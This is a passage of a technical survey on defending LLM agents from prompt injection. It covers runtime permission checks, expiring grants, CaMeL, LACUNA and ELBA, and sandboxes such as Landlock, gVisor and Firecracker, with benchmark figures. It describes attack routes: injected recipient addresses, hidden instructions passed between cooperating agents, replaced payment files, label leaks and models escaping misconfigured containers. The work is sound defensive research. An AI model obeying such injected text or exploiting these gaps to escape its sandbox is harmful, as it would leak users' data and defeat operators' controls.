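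The two runtimes differ in many ways besides what happens when a check fails, and Flash-Lite was the only model that ran on both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary structural limits systematically. With both kinds of guidance, Claude Code and Codex had unsafe rates within three percentage points of OpenClaw's for the same models, but the researchers hadn't analysed either tool's source code.

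A command can also be permitted even when its effect is unacceptable. In one task, Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI used a single valid call to share confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements in all ten runs with service instructions. A tool that could share only one file at a time, and only with recipients on a fixed list, would have limited the damage whether or not the safety checker was working.

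The case for failing closed doesn't depend on this experiment, because an attacker can try to make a check fail, for instance by sending a message so long that the checker times out. If the check fails open, the action then goes ahead unchecked. Failing closed also means that an outage in the checker stops legitimate work. Jin and colleagues list fail-closed execution among the safeguards for irreversible effects, such as deleting, sending or publishing. If the shop's refund check depends on the parcel carrier's records and the carrier's service is down, the runtime should pass the case to staff.

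### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. Jin and colleagues include it among the threats to agent runtimes, where a model may use a permitted capability for someone or some purpose the owner didn't intend.

Suppose the shop pays refunds as voucher codes in its replies. Ada writes in to claim a refund for order 1182, which belongs to Ben. The model calls `refund_order(1182)`. The agent has permission to refund orders, the order exists and its parcel is missing, so every check passes and Ada receives Ben's refund.

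A list of the agent's permissions can't prevent this, because it doesn't show whose request the agent is acting on. The agent serves all customers, so its permissions have to cover all their orders. Removing `refund_order` would stop Ada, but it would also stop Ben from getting his own refund.

The runtime can send the customer's verified identity with each call, and the refund service can check that the order belongs to that customer. This works as long as every tool makes the check. Alternatively, the runtime can number the current customer's orders and let the model choose from the list, as it does with attachments. If Ada is the customer, "order 2" always means one of her orders, and the model has no way to refer to Ben's. Security engineers often prefer this capability-style design because a reference to an object also carries the right to use it, so programmers can't forget a separate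 permission check.

The download helper in Semantic Kernel was also a confused deputy. It used the host account's permissions to write files for whoever controlled the model's output.

Neither repair checks whether the customer wanted the action. If Ben forwards a message that contains hidden instructions, the agent may cancel Ben's own order, and the identity check passes because the order is his. To catch this, the runtime needs data-flow tracking to identify which text led to the call.

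### Grants that end with the task

A permission can stop being appropriate partway through a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this problem in coding agents. In its main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and has to carry it over into a second, which it needs to access only for that step. Under an ordinary allowlist, the second file stays writable until the task ends, and an attacker can exploit this through hostile text that the agent reads in the meantime.

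Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that sits between the model and its tools and enforces a contract written before the task begins. The contract specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, which events end each grant and what is always forbidden. A grant works as follows:

1. The model requests access to the second file. The request by itself reads and changes nothing.
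2. The monitor looks for a rule in the contract that covers this file, this kind of access and the current phase of the work. It gives no weight to the model's reasons.
3. If a rule applies, the monitor creates handles, which are opaque references that each work for one file and one kind of access during this grant only. They appear in the model's next list of options.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
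5. When the tests pass, the monitor closes the grant, removes the handles from the list and refuses any later call that uses one.

Model output can't close, extend or reopen a grant, even if it states that the task is finished or needs more time. Only trusted events can do that, such as the result of a test that the monitor launched or a decision by an authenticated person. The file's name stays in the conversation after the grant closes, but it gives no access. The monitor also has to check each handle immediately before the action takes effect, or a call that it has already approved could take effect after the grant closes.

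To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs without leaving the permitted scope. When the agent then tried to reread the file, PORTICO blocked it all ten times, while the other version allowed it every time. In six more trials, a model used a handle once for its proper purpose, then received a hostile instruction to use it again to write a file, alter version-control data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six forbidden actions, and the version without withdrawal allowed them all.

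One would expect such clean results from comparing a system that withdraws access with one that doesn't. They confirm that the mechanism works, but Santos-Grueiro warns against using the six trials to estimate how often attackers would succeed.

The experiments also tested whether hiding unavailable options from the model helps. When the model could see every option and the same rules were enforced, there were still no forbidden actions that ran. Compared with trials where unavailable options were hidden, the model made more refused attempts in one set (84 against 67) but fewer in another (39 against 48). The protection therefore comes from the check before each action, and a short list of options is mainly a convenience.

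The shop could apply the idea to refunds by having the runtime offer `refund_order` only after the carrier's system reports a parcel lost, only for that order, and only until the refund has gone through. A hostile email then couldn't cause a refund for any other order. The email's author must not be able to produce the event that makes the tool available, so a customer's statement that the parcel never came isn't enough.

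### What narrow tools cost in completed tasks

Developers often object that narrow tools make agents less useful. *Lingering Authority* is one of the few papers to measure whether they do. It tested Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 37 coding tasks that required work across file boundaries and 17 scenarios that placed forbidden resources within the agent's reach. Each task and scenario ran five times under each access policy.

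| Access policy | Coding runs completed | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 100% |
| Fixed allowlist | 97% | 82% |
| Coarse sandbox | 97% | 86% |
| Narrow start plus grants on request | 87% | 0% |
| Narrow start only | 21% | 0% |

The objection is right about narrow tools that can't be widened, since an agent limited to them failed about four tasks in five. Grants recovered most of the loss. The remaining ten-point loss came partly from grants that were still too small and from actions the contract gave the model no way to request. The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the same contract both defined the forbidden actions and blocked them.

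Withdrawing access can keep the agent from finishing its task. In supplementary runs on real Python projects, the agent succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with withdrawal and in all 42 without it. Some grants had closed before the agent finished using them, and some models didn't request access again. In the main test on such projects, however, the agent completed all 14 tasks under every policy. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write, which may be the largest burden for a team whose tasks change every day.

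How much an agent loses from narrow permissions depends on how predictable its work is. The coding tasks in the table were chosen because they cross boundaries. In a third set, where the goal was ordinary but the surrounding material was hostile or too broad, agents completed 94 per cent of runs with the narrow start alone and 100 per cent with grants. The shop's agent is probably closer to this set, because it does the same few jobs for every customer. The comparison by Li and colleagues is also mildly reassuring, because OpenClaw has stricter defaults than Gemini CLI and its task success was only one to four points lower.

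Most of the loss becomes visible once the agent is in use, because refused calls leave a record. Santos-Grueiro recommends widening only the boundary that blocked legitimate work. If the shop's log shows that customers keep asking to correct a delivery address, an engineer can add a `change_address` tool that works only on the customer's own orders and only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

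## Checking plans and data flows before the agent acts

The shop could narrow its customer-service tools because the runtime already had most of the arguments, such as which customer had written in. Other jobs need a value that appears only in untrusted text. Suppose the shop's owner has a separate office-assistant agent that can read her mail, open her documents and call `send_document(file, recipient)`. She asks it to send a supplier contract to the address in her accountant's latest email. The runtime can't set the recipient in advance, and anyone who wrote part of that email could have put a different address in it. The agent would then send the contract to a stranger through a valid, permitted call.

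Researchers have tried to close this gap by checking an agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) and its data flow (which values end up in which arguments).

### Planning before reading

In the basic agent loop, hostile text in one tool's result can determine the next action. In plan-then-execute, the model lists all the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a separate component, the executor, carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that text arriving later can't add a step because the list is already fixed. The paper also recommends giving the executor only the tool for its current step, in case the executor is itself a model.

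The plan for the owner's request is to read the email, find the address, open the contract and send it. An injected instruction to forward her whole mailbox has no effect, since no step forwards mail. But an attacker can still inject an address, because the executor sends the contract to whatever address it finds. Del Rosario and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent looks up a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the web page can't add a step, but can put a phishing message into the summary.

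A fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. If the accountant asks in the email for a different version of the contract, the agent can only fail or request a new plan. Showing the planner this email would expose it to injection again, so a safe design can give the planner little more than notice that a step failed.

### A second model for untrusted text

Finding the right address in an email usually takes a language model, which has to read the hostile text. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a planning model that has access to the tools but sees only trusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The runtime stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the planning model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return a wrong address, but that model can't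 send anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents a system called CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its main parts. A request runs like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
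2. A custom interpreter runs the program. The values stay inside the interpreter, out of the planning model's sight.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format.
4. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. A value computed from two others takes the sources of both, and only the readers that both allow.
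5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the operator's policy for that tool. The policy examines the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL calls these records "capabilities". The usual term in information-flow research, "label", is clearer because the records describe values and don't grant a program any authority.

### Which check stops the wrong address

In simplified form, the planning model might write this program for the owner's request:

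```python
mail = latest_mail(sender="accountant")
address = ask_reader("Where should the contract go?", mail)
contract = open_document("supplier-contract")
send_document(contract, recipient=address)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The interpreter labels the values as follows, taking the contract's readers from its sharing settings.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
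| `mail` | everyone who wrote part of the email | owner, accountant |
| `address` | the owner's request and the email | owner, accountant |
| `contract` | the company's document store | owner, accountant, supplier |

Suppose the accountant's email quotes a message from a stranger, with a hidden line that gives the stranger's address as the destination, and the quarantined model returns that address. The policy for `send_document` requires the recipient to be one of the contract's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the call before the document is sent. The fixed plan wouldn't stop the attack, because the program still sends one document to one address, and neither would the format check, because the stranger's address is valid.

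If the email gives the accountant's own address, the call goes through. If the accountant asks for the contract to go to a new colleague, the policy blocks the call unless the owner approves an exception. An operator could set a stricter policy that blocks any recipient taken from an email, but the assistant could then never do this task. Much of CaMeL's usefulness therefore depends on how well the policies fit the work.

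### CaMeL's results

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel. AgentDojo combines each task with injected instructions and counts how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) reprints CaMeL's published results for two models. None of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini-high.

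Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and compared CaMeL with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it. The researchers had set no policies, so the whole improvement came from separating the plan from the untrusted text.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off. Some of the attacked runs never finished, and the last column counts only those that did.

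| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few attacks that got past the fixed plan, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The benchmark probably understates the policies' value. In 97 of its 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so those attacks fail even if nothing checks the data.

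Two of the successful attacks exploited an unusual plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The program was in effect an interpreter, so it gave the choice of action back to the file's author.

Tests by developers of competing systems show lower task completion for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in an adapted run but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar result with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and explains that the planning model usually wrote the code to look things up but not the code for the action the user wanted, so both the attack and the task failed. These tests ran CaMeL through adapters or with a model its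 designers hadn't tuned it for, so they don't show the best it can do. Even so, the results show that a low attack success rate means little without the number of completed tasks.

### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's choice of branch. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "poor" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that branch, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has this flaw, which researchers first described in the 1970s. They also found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted.

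CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter, can also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. One blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, but a hostile program that keeps retrying can extract a whole secret. In CaMeL's normal use, the planning model has read nothing hostile, so nothing prompts it to write such a program. The leak becomes a risk if the attacker also controls the planning model's output.

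To rule out leaks of this kind, Garby and colleagues designed a small language, LLMbda, in which the retry loop also runs under label tracking. They wrote a machine-checked proof that changing a secret can't affect the public results, except by changing whether the program finishes. Their agent first tests each plan in a simulated world, so that a failed attempt can't carry untrusted data into the next one. A plan can also mark a particular value as trusted in advance, such as the contents of a file the user named. With these exceptions, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, twice as many as CaMeL. It is still a research prototype and has run only the banking tasks, under a subset of CaMeL's policies.

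Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack on three agents that all ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent collected information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction, which ended up in the summary that the coordinator pasted into its request. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

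The mistake is the same as pasting a search term into an SQL command, and the fix resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends its instruction separately from the untrusted values, and the receiving planner sees only the instruction. This reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.2 to 0.0 per cent in the benchmark. Such a small difference means the benchmark hardly tests the flaw, so the constructed attack is better evidence of it.

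### Running CaMeL in a company

Every tool in CaMeL needs a policy, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) expects duplicated and inconsistent rules to accumulate. It recommends a common policy language with reusable rules, such as a rule that allows sharing only within the company.

They would also make checks stricter for actions that could do more harm. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check of where the data came from. Moving a file into a shared folder would need the user's confirmation if any argument was untrusted. Sending mail or money would need the full policy check and strong proof of the user's identity. This seems sensible, because people learn to click without reading when approval requests are frequent. But an action that looks harmless can still set up a harmful one, as in the `write_file` example.

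A second model adds delay and token use. Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser where the input has a fixed structure. They say these measures cut delay and token use by up to half in internal tests, but publish no details. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports extra token use of 1.88 times what the undefended agent uses. A version of Fides, a related design that consults its planner again at every step, added 29.6 times the undefended agent's use.

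### LACUNA's typed gaps

CaMeL waits until a program is running to check its tool calls. A compiler for a typed language can reject a program before any of it runs, and LACUNA, which a team at the Swiss university EPFL presented in May 2026, uses a compiler to check an agent's actions. The agent is a program in the language Scala with gaps in it, each marked with the type of result it must produce. When the program reaches a gap, the following happens:

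1. The runtime sends the model the task, the required type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables and functions available at that point.
2. The model writes Scala code to fill the gap.
3. The runtime inserts the code into the surrounding source and passes it to the Scala compiler, which applies the same rules as it does to code written by hand.
4. If the code compiles, it runs. If it doesn't, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a set limit.

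The generated code may contain further gaps, so the agent can look at a result before deciding what to do next. The compiler checks each gap when the program reaches it.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with code that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. Python would subtract the money before reaching the error. In LACUNA, the compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. The guarantee covers only faults that the compiler can detect. Code that compiles may still stop halfway, for example because a network connection fails.

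Scala's optional capture checking extends the guarantee to what the code is allowed to do, by recording in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. The generated code can send mail only if the developer makes the mail capability available at that gap, and it can't return a function that keeps the capability for later use.

Capture checking can also protect confidential data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a container called `Classified` for this. Generated code can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so the code can't print them, write them to a file or send them anywhere, and the result stays in the container. LACUNA lets such a function call a trusted model on the user's machine. The owner's assistant could then use an online model to plan a comparison of two contracts without that model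 seeing their text.

LACUNA runs text from a model as code, which the shop removed `eval` to avoid. But the code is in Scala, whose safe mode forbids starting other programs and using reflection, which lets a program look up functions by name as it runs. Zhao and colleagues advise treating the generated code as ordinary untrusted code if safe mode is off. The code runs inside the agent's own process, so a bug in the compiler could expose everything that process holds. LACUNA can't be a closed-world binary because it needs a compiler at run time and loads new code.

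### What the LACUNA experiments found

The team first ran about 400 test cases that combined handwritten code with valid or faulty generated code, and all passed. On the 830 research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the compiler rejected 8.6 per cent of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, and the agent answered 27.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking does not reduce accuracy, but they don't report a run without checking on those questions.

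The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench does include a comparison, with an agent that calls the same tools in the ordinary way.

| Model | Ordinary tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

The DeepSeek result is a substantial loss of 14 points, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as on par. On the retail tasks, which most resemble the shop's work, LACUNA solved 58.8 per cent and ordinary tool calls 80.9 per cent. This may be partly because models are trained on less Scala than Python. The smaller Gemini model did worst, and the compiler rejected 89 per cent of the code that model wrote for the telecom tasks.

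For prompt injection, the team compared its own AgentDojo runs with the figures from the CaMeL paper. The percentages are tasks completed.

| System and model | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 949 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 of 949 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 949 |
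| LACUNA, o4-mini-high | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 of 949 |

Neither system is clearly more useful. LACUNA does better with Gemini, mainly because CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks, and CaMeL does better with o4-mini-high. CaMeL has the slightly better security record. LACUNA doesn't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs, and Zhao and colleagues say the successful attacks are consistent with this limitation.

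### CaMeL and LACUNA compared

| | CaMeL | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | before each tool call, with the actual values | before each piece of code runs, without the values |
| What must work | the interpreter, the labels and the policies; the planner must have read only trusted text | the Scala compiler, the runtime and the developer's choice of capabilities at each gap |
| What it can't express | a new step chosen after reading untrusted text | a limit on a particular value, unless the developer builds it into a type or a tool |

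LACUNA fits the assumption that the attacker controls model output better than CaMeL does, because its capability checks don't depend on the model being trustworthy. If an attacker controls CaMeL's planner, the fixed plan offers no protection, leaving only the policies as a defense.

The owner's contract is a harder case for LACUNA. An address from a hostile email and an address that she typed herself are both text, so code that uses either one compiles. To tell them apart, the developer needs a separate type for trusted addresses. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows how this works with an agent that builds bibliographies. Its file-writing function accepts only records of the type `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches records from a publications database can create one. The model can sort and filter the records but can't invent any. In the owner's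 case, `send_document` could require a trusted address, which only a lookup in her contacts could create.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two approaches in a Haskell system called ELBA. The compiler checks the agent's code before it runs, and labels track the data while it runs. When a model reads untrusted text, its privileges drop to those of the text's source, as David C recommended. It can then call only the tools that the source is allowed to influence.

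In Zhou and colleagues' first test, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, recent models resisted all 105 standard attacks in both ELBA and CaMeL, even with policies off. Because these attacks were too easy to resist, the researchers simulated a successful injection by replacing a compromised model's task with the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 310 of 735 attacks succeeded against ELBA with Claude Opus 4.7, and 114 with GPT-5.4. With policies, none succeeded with any of the four models tested, but the number of completed tasks fell from 523 to 351 with Opus and from 558 to 338 with GPT-5.4. This test comes closest to assuming that the attacker writes the model's output. It suggests that enforcement still stops attacks under that assumption, but also prevents the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

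### Wrong content in a permitted action

None of these systems can check whether a permitted value is true. Only two of the 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded, and both used the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent followed the user's request and made the attacker's payment, using a file that its plan had declared it would trust. Blocking every payment based on a file would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. Garby and colleagues note that similar cases account for most of the few attacks that get past CaMeL and other systems of this kind.

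The same problem affects any field that holds free text. A policy can establish that a summary came from the accountant's email and that the owner may read it, but not that the figures in it are right. Agents that operate a screen are especially vulnerable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a check in which models inspected the page for manipulation, but the check couldn't reliably tell fake cookie banners from real ones without also obstructing legitimate tasks. For payments and other actions that the owner can't reverse, the remaining defence is to confirm the details with someone through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

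### When the request comes from a stranger

CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. This assumption holds for the owner's assistant, but the shop's customer-service agent takes its requests from strangers' emails. The planning model has to read an email to plan for the customer's request, but reading it lets an attacker influence the plan.

The shop's programmers can solve this by writing the plan themselves. A quarantined model reads each email and picks one of three answers: "refund", "order status" or "other". A fixed program then takes the matching branch, and staff handle anything under "other". An attacker can still choose the branch by writing a suitable email, so each branch has to be safe for any sender. The refund branch is safe if it pays only when the carrier has reported that customer's own parcel lost.

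This design needs neither a planning model nor a compiler at run time, but it handles only the requests its programmers foresaw. An assistant that must decide its next step from what it reads needs something closer to ELBA, where it still chooses its own actions but loses privileges as it reads.

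## Isolating generated code with operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

The shop's customer-service agent never runs model-generated code, but the agent used by the shop's data analyst has to. When she asks whether customers who complain about packaging return more goods in winter, the agent writes a Python program and runs it on an export of the year's orders. The export includes the reasons customers typed for their returns. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the agent may then write and run the program the attacker wants.

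An agent runtime must run generated code where it can do little harm. The code can do any calculation in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or contact a server, it must make a system call, a request to the kernel. A sandbox either limits these requests or sends them somewhere other than the host's kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in which components must be free of flaws to contain the code.

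The host's kernel is the main concern. gVisor's *Security Model* describes kernel bugs reachable through system calls as the most common form of exploit, partly because most kernels are written in C. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel controls every process and file on the machine, regardless of the sandbox's rules.

### Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature of the same name that lets a program give up access to files and network ports. The program lists the kinds of action the kernel should control, then adds rules that permit some of them for particular directories or ports. The kernel denies every controlled action that no rule permits. The restrictions also apply to every process the program starts, and the program can add more restrictions but never remove any.

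None of this requires administrator rights. The analyst's runtime can restrict a Python process just before it loads the generated code, so that the process can read the Python installation and the export, write to one scratch directory, and open no other files.

Landlock has several gaps. Files that the process opened before the restriction stay usable, so the runtime must close any sensitive ones first. The network rules restrict ports but not servers, so allowing port 443 for encrypted web traffic lets the process connect to any website. Landlock still cannot restrict some actions, such as changing a file's permissions.

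The available rules also depend on the kernel version. The newest documentation, dated October 2026, includes rules for Linux capabilities and namespaces, but the documentation for Linux 7.2 lists only file and port rules. Salaün advises programs to enforce whatever the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. That suits a text editor guarding against its own bugs, but it could let code that an attacker may have written run without a restriction the runtime depends on. The runtime should refuse to run such code if the kernel lacks a necessary rule.

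Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls by their type and numeric arguments. A filter can forbid the call that starts other programs, but it can't tell files apart because it can't read the memory that holds their names. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as a way to expose less of the kernel. Developers often use Landlock to limit which files the code can access and seccomp to block system calls it doesn't need.

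macOS has a built-in equivalent, Seatbelt, which Claude Code uses. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool that builds a sandbox from kernel features. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the restrictions also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts.

All these restrictions fail if the permitted system calls can reach a flaw in the host's kernel, or if the rules permit too much. The developers of gVisor, an alternative, describe code confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have an interest in saying so, but their reason is good. Some programs require very broad system calls, such as `ioctl`, which passes commands to device drivers, and writing a safe filter for those programs can be impossible.

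### Containers

Kernel features called namespaces give a container its own view of files, processes and the network, and control groups limit its memory and processor time. Salaün warns that namespaces are not designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted code can manipulate them. On Linux, a process without special rights can create a user namespace, and inside it the process holds every administrator capability. Those capabilities don't apply to the host, but they let the process reach kernel code that it couldn't reach before. An operator should block the creation of user namespaces unless the generated code needs them.

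A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat it just as it can defeat Landlock. A flaw in the software that sets up the container, or a careless setting, can also defeat it. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a March 2026 benchmark in which frontier models were able to escape misconfigured containers, and models have advanced since then.

### gVisor's second kernel

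gVisor places another kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that handles the code's system calls itself. When the analyst's program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. The Sentry never passes a call through. If it needs something from the host, it makes a separate call, and a seccomp filter restricts which calls it can make. A companion process called the Gofer supplies the files that the operator has shared.

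To reach the host, an attacker needs one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel that can be exploited through the few calls the Sentry is permitted to make. gVisor's developers point out that the two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. The Sentry also benefits from Go's memory safety.

gVisor leaves some attacks to other defences. It relies on the host and the hardware to prevent side channels, in which a program infers secrets from the processor's behaviour, and on control groups to stop code from exhausting the machine. An attacker who never leaves the sandbox can still use everything in it, including the order export.

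Intercepting system calls slows them down. gVisor (2021) published measurements by the Chinese company Ant for one of the simplest calls, which requests a process ID. The call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, or 236 with a defence against a processor flaw turned on. Under gVisor, it took 830 nanoseconds when intercepted using virtualisation hardware and 6,249 when intercepted using ptrace. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the method introduced in gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) is faster than ptrace and has become the default.

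Even at the ptrace speed, an analysis that made 100,000 such calls would take only about 0.6 seconds longer. Calls that read files or use the network add more delay. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that the overhead mainly affects programs that make many system calls and do little work between them, such as fast databases. A program that spends most of its time on arithmetic will hardly slow down.

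Compatibility may be a bigger problem for coding agents. If the Sentry lacks a Linux feature, code in the sandbox can't use it. A gVisor post on software-engineering tasks describes checking tens of thousands of cases for failures that occur only in its sandbox. Possible causes include missing system files, small differences in file-system behaviour, and timing faults that slower system calls make more likely. An analyst's agent with a fixed set of libraries will run into fewer of these failures than an agent that has to run any project's build tools.

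### Firecracker and other virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the code a complete kernel of its own, called the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. Code that takes over the guest kernel still controls only the guest. To get out, it needs a flaw in one of the following:

- KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines
- the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates disks and network cards for the guest
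- the processor itself

The monitor can be a large target. The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of a research paper from Amazon, says the popular combination of KVM and the monitor QEMU has over a million lines of code and uses up to 270 different system calls. Amazon's cloud services had to run any program a customer supplied, which ruled out sandboxes tied to one programming language. Amazon therefore built Firecracker, a monitor designed for short jobs and containers.

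The Linux news site LWN reports that each Firecracker process runs a single virtual machine. According to Firecracker's own description, in production a program called the jailer confines that process with control groups, namespaces and seccomp, then drops its privileges. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is therefore still inside something like a container.

gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but they dispute that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself. They argue that code in the host's kernel that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the supporting programs often run without a sandbox. The jailer answers the second objection. The first is a reason to choose a monitor that imitates few devices.

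A virtual machine has to start its own kernel and reserve memory. Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, is designed to start a small guest within 125 milliseconds and use at most 5 MiB of memory on top of the guest's own. Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which some rented servers don't provide.

Anthropic ran into other problems with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version ran the whole agent inside a full virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity there. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't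 replace live monitoring.

### WebAssembly

A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls. It can read and write its own block of memory and call the functions that the host program supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program cannot open them.

The protection fails if the WebAssembly engine or one of the supplied functions has a flaw. It also fails if the host supplies too much, as happened with Terrarium and mcp-run-python, the two sandboxes that run Python through Pyodide. As with Monty, running the engine in its own process is safer.

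NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes running the model's Python code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The server sends the code in a web page along with Pyodide, which runs it there. The browser's sandbox protects the user's computer, and one user's code never runs on a machine that serves another. The analyst could get her charts this way, and the shop wouldn't need a server to run generated code.

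In NVIDIA's example, a malicious program fails because a library is missing. This is weak protection, since an attacker can include the necessary code in the program. Another risk, which NVIDIA's post doesn't discuss, is that Python code in Pyodide can normally use the page's JavaScript, which may be able to send requests with the user's login. The shop should serve the page from a separate web address where the analyst isn't logged in.

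WebAssembly suits calculations and charts. It doesn't suit a coding agent, which needs to start compilers and other ordinary programs.

### How Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, is meant for a developer's own machine, where it has to start quickly and work without administrator rights. Landlock or seccomp enforces rules in the kernel if they are fixed before the command starts, such as which directories it may read. If a decision depends on something that happens during the run, such as which server the command tries to contact, a supervisor process makes it. Sandlock denies any action that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can evaluate safely.

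A command that contacts a server goes through these steps:

1. Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself and waits until the supervisor is ready.
2. The command starts. The kernel handles most of its system calls directly.
3. When the command tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
4. The supervisor copies the requested address and compares the copy with the list of permitted servers.
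5. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its copy, and the command continues.

The supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. If it only approved the call and let the kernel finish it, the kernel would read the address again from the command's memory, where another thread could have replaced it after the check. Several agents' file tools had this check-then-use fault. When a command starts another program, the supervisor can't act in its place, so it freezes every process that could alter the arguments while it inspects them. If it can't freeze those processes, it denies the call.

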